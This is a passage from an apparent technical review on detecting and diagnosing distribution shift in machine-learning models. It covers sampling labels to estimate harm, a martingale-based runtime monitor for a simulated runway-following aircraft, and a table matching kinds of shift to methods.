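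A distribution shift can lower a model's accuracy even when no one is attacking it. Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another with the same classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and another's fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. The first lost almost twice as many percentage points as the second on the same photographs. Inspecting the photographs alone could not have revealed that gap, because it depends on the network. The two collections differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference lowered the accuracy.

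In their research review, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, because an input's familiarity doesn't always show whether it is safe.

### Estimating harm from a few labels

To find out whether a shift is harmful, someone has to compare the model's answers with correct ones. To reduce this work, Rabanser and colleagues label only the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target data. If the model does much worse on these than on source images, they call the shift harmful. They report needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images in the sample, which would mean 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

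Suppose 10% of the hospital's new X-rays come from a new scanner. The model is right on 60% of those and 90% of the others, so its overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. If 53% of the flagged images come from the new scanner, as in the tuberculosis example, the model will be right on about 74% of the flagged images.

| 50 labelled images | Expected accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
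| Random sample of flagged images | 74% | ±12 points |
| Random sample of all new images | 87% | ±9 points |

With 50 labels, the flagged images would reveal a problem because the top of their range (86%) is below 90%, but the random sample wouldn't because its range includes 90%. However, an engineer who took 74% as the model's accuracy on all the new X-rays would overestimate the fall by a factor of five. Estimating the overall accuracy to within three points would take about 480 randomly chosen X-rays.

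Flagged images are useful for checking whether the model performs poorly on the changed inputs, but measuring how much the shift affects overall performance requires random images. The two samples give similar results only when the flagged images are typical of the new data, which is more likely if the shift affects every image.

The way the algorithm chooses images can also make a harmless shift look harmful. A model usually makes more errors on low-confidence images, even if nothing has changed. If the page flags images for low confidence, the engineer should therefore compare them with source images of equally low confidence.

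The method also depends on getting correct labels, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A radiologist can label 50 X-rays in an afternoon, but a bank may have to wait months to learn whether a customer repays a loan. Two of Leest and colleagues' focus groups reported that such delays kept them from checking their models in reasonable time.

### Sorting shifts automatically

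If a team knows in advance which shifts are likely, software can look for each one separately. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, did this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. They wanted to distinguish a failing camera, which changes the images, from a new airport, which also changes the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. Their system works as follows:

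1. One monitor receives the camera images, and another receives the position and heading errors.
2. Each monitor has a small neural network that compares two samples and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess.
3. Each monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After n predictions, of which S were right, the score is

   M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

4. A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 100.

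A correct prediction multiplies the score by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. If the network's predictions are at chance, these factors average to 1, so the expected score stays the same and the score is a *martingale*. Doob's inequality then implies that the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Each monitor therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm over its whole run, unlike a daily test at the 5% level.

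The system needs at least 13 correct predictions in a row to raise an alarm. When the researchers added noise to the images, it raised one after 14.9 predictions on average, so the network was rarely wrong. It took 21.7 predictions to detect a new airport. An older martingale method took 38.1 predictions to detect the noise and 62.8 to detect the new airport. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 repetitions of the experiment.

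The researchers also measured what happens when a team chooses the wrong remedy. The remedy for a failing camera was to replace it, and the remedy for a new airport was to retrain the model with more weight on recent data. The table gives the model's mean squared error, which was 0.17 before the shift.

| Response | Failing camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining with equal weight on all data | 0.549 | 0.430 |
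| The remedy for the other problem | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| The right remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

In a simulation, replacing a working camera at a new airport barely helped. The results support the claim that teams need to identify the cause of a shift as well as detect it, but the simulation included only two problems, each with a known remedy.

A third monitor tracked changes in brightness. When the images changed in brightness, all three monitors raised alarms, so the diagnosis depended on which alarm came first. The brightness monitor was first 89% of the time, and the camera monitor was first in the remaining cases. When the cause was a failing camera or a new airport, the correct monitor was always first.

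Hindy and colleagues tested their monitors on the shifts they had designed them for. An unexpected shift would probably also set off one of the monitors and give the engineer the wrong diagnosis. Fog, for example, changes the images without moving the runway, so it might look like a failing camera. Ferreira and colleagues put sensor faults and bad weather in the same category of shift, but a backup camera would help only with the faults. A person has an advantage here because they can tell fog from a broken lens by looking at a few of the images.

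Even with automatic sorting, people therefore still have to decide which shifts to expect, recognise the ones they didn't expect, find the event that caused the alarm and check whether the shift is harmful.

### Which method to use for which shift

No study has compared looking at examples with the other methods across all types of shift, so the table combines direct evidence, calculations and inference.

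| Change | Where to start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or corrupted data | Pipeline logs and data-quality statistics | Evidence: data faults were the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions held by Leest and colleagues |
| New class | Flagged examples, shown to someone who knows the subject | Inference from studies in which people recognised familiar things in small images |
| Obvious change of style or subject | Flagged examples next to source examples | Evidence, but mixed: 58 of Olson and colleagues' 60 participants found the hats, and only nine found the neckties |
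| Image size, file format or recording device | Metadata | Inference: networks detect traces of image size that a page of thumbnails would hide |
| Fine texture | Statistical tests, then logs to find the cause | Evidence that people miss such differences and networks detect them; inference that logs would explain them |
| Class proportions | A random sample with correct labels | Calculation: about 290 images to tell 10% from 5% |
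| Change in about 2% of inputs | Flagged examples | Calculation: 50 random images have a 36% chance of showing none; evidence that people miss rare targets |
| Disappearance of a group | Metadata, or source examples that have become rare | Inference: the missing group can't appear among the new inputs |
| Shift that the team expects | A dedicated monitor, then a look at some examples | Evidence from simulations by Hindy and colleagues; inference for the second step |
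| Harm from any shift | Labelled samples, both flagged and random | Evidence: Rabanser and colleagues found a clear shift that left accuracy unchanged |

The engineer at the hospital doesn't know in advance which row applies. The logs are a sensible place to start because they are quick to check. They would show that the hospital had replaced the scanner a week before the alarm, and the engineer could then confirm from the flagged X-rays that the new images are darker.

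But the new scanner might not explain why hazy patches have become more common. In the earlier example, 30% of patients would have pneumonia if the cause was an epidemic, and about 16% if it was a covariate shift. If a radiologist correctly diagnosed 200 randomly chosen X-rays, the margin of error would be about six points in the first case and five in the second, which is small enough to tell the two causes apart. The diagnoses would also let the engineer estimate the model's accuracy on the new data.
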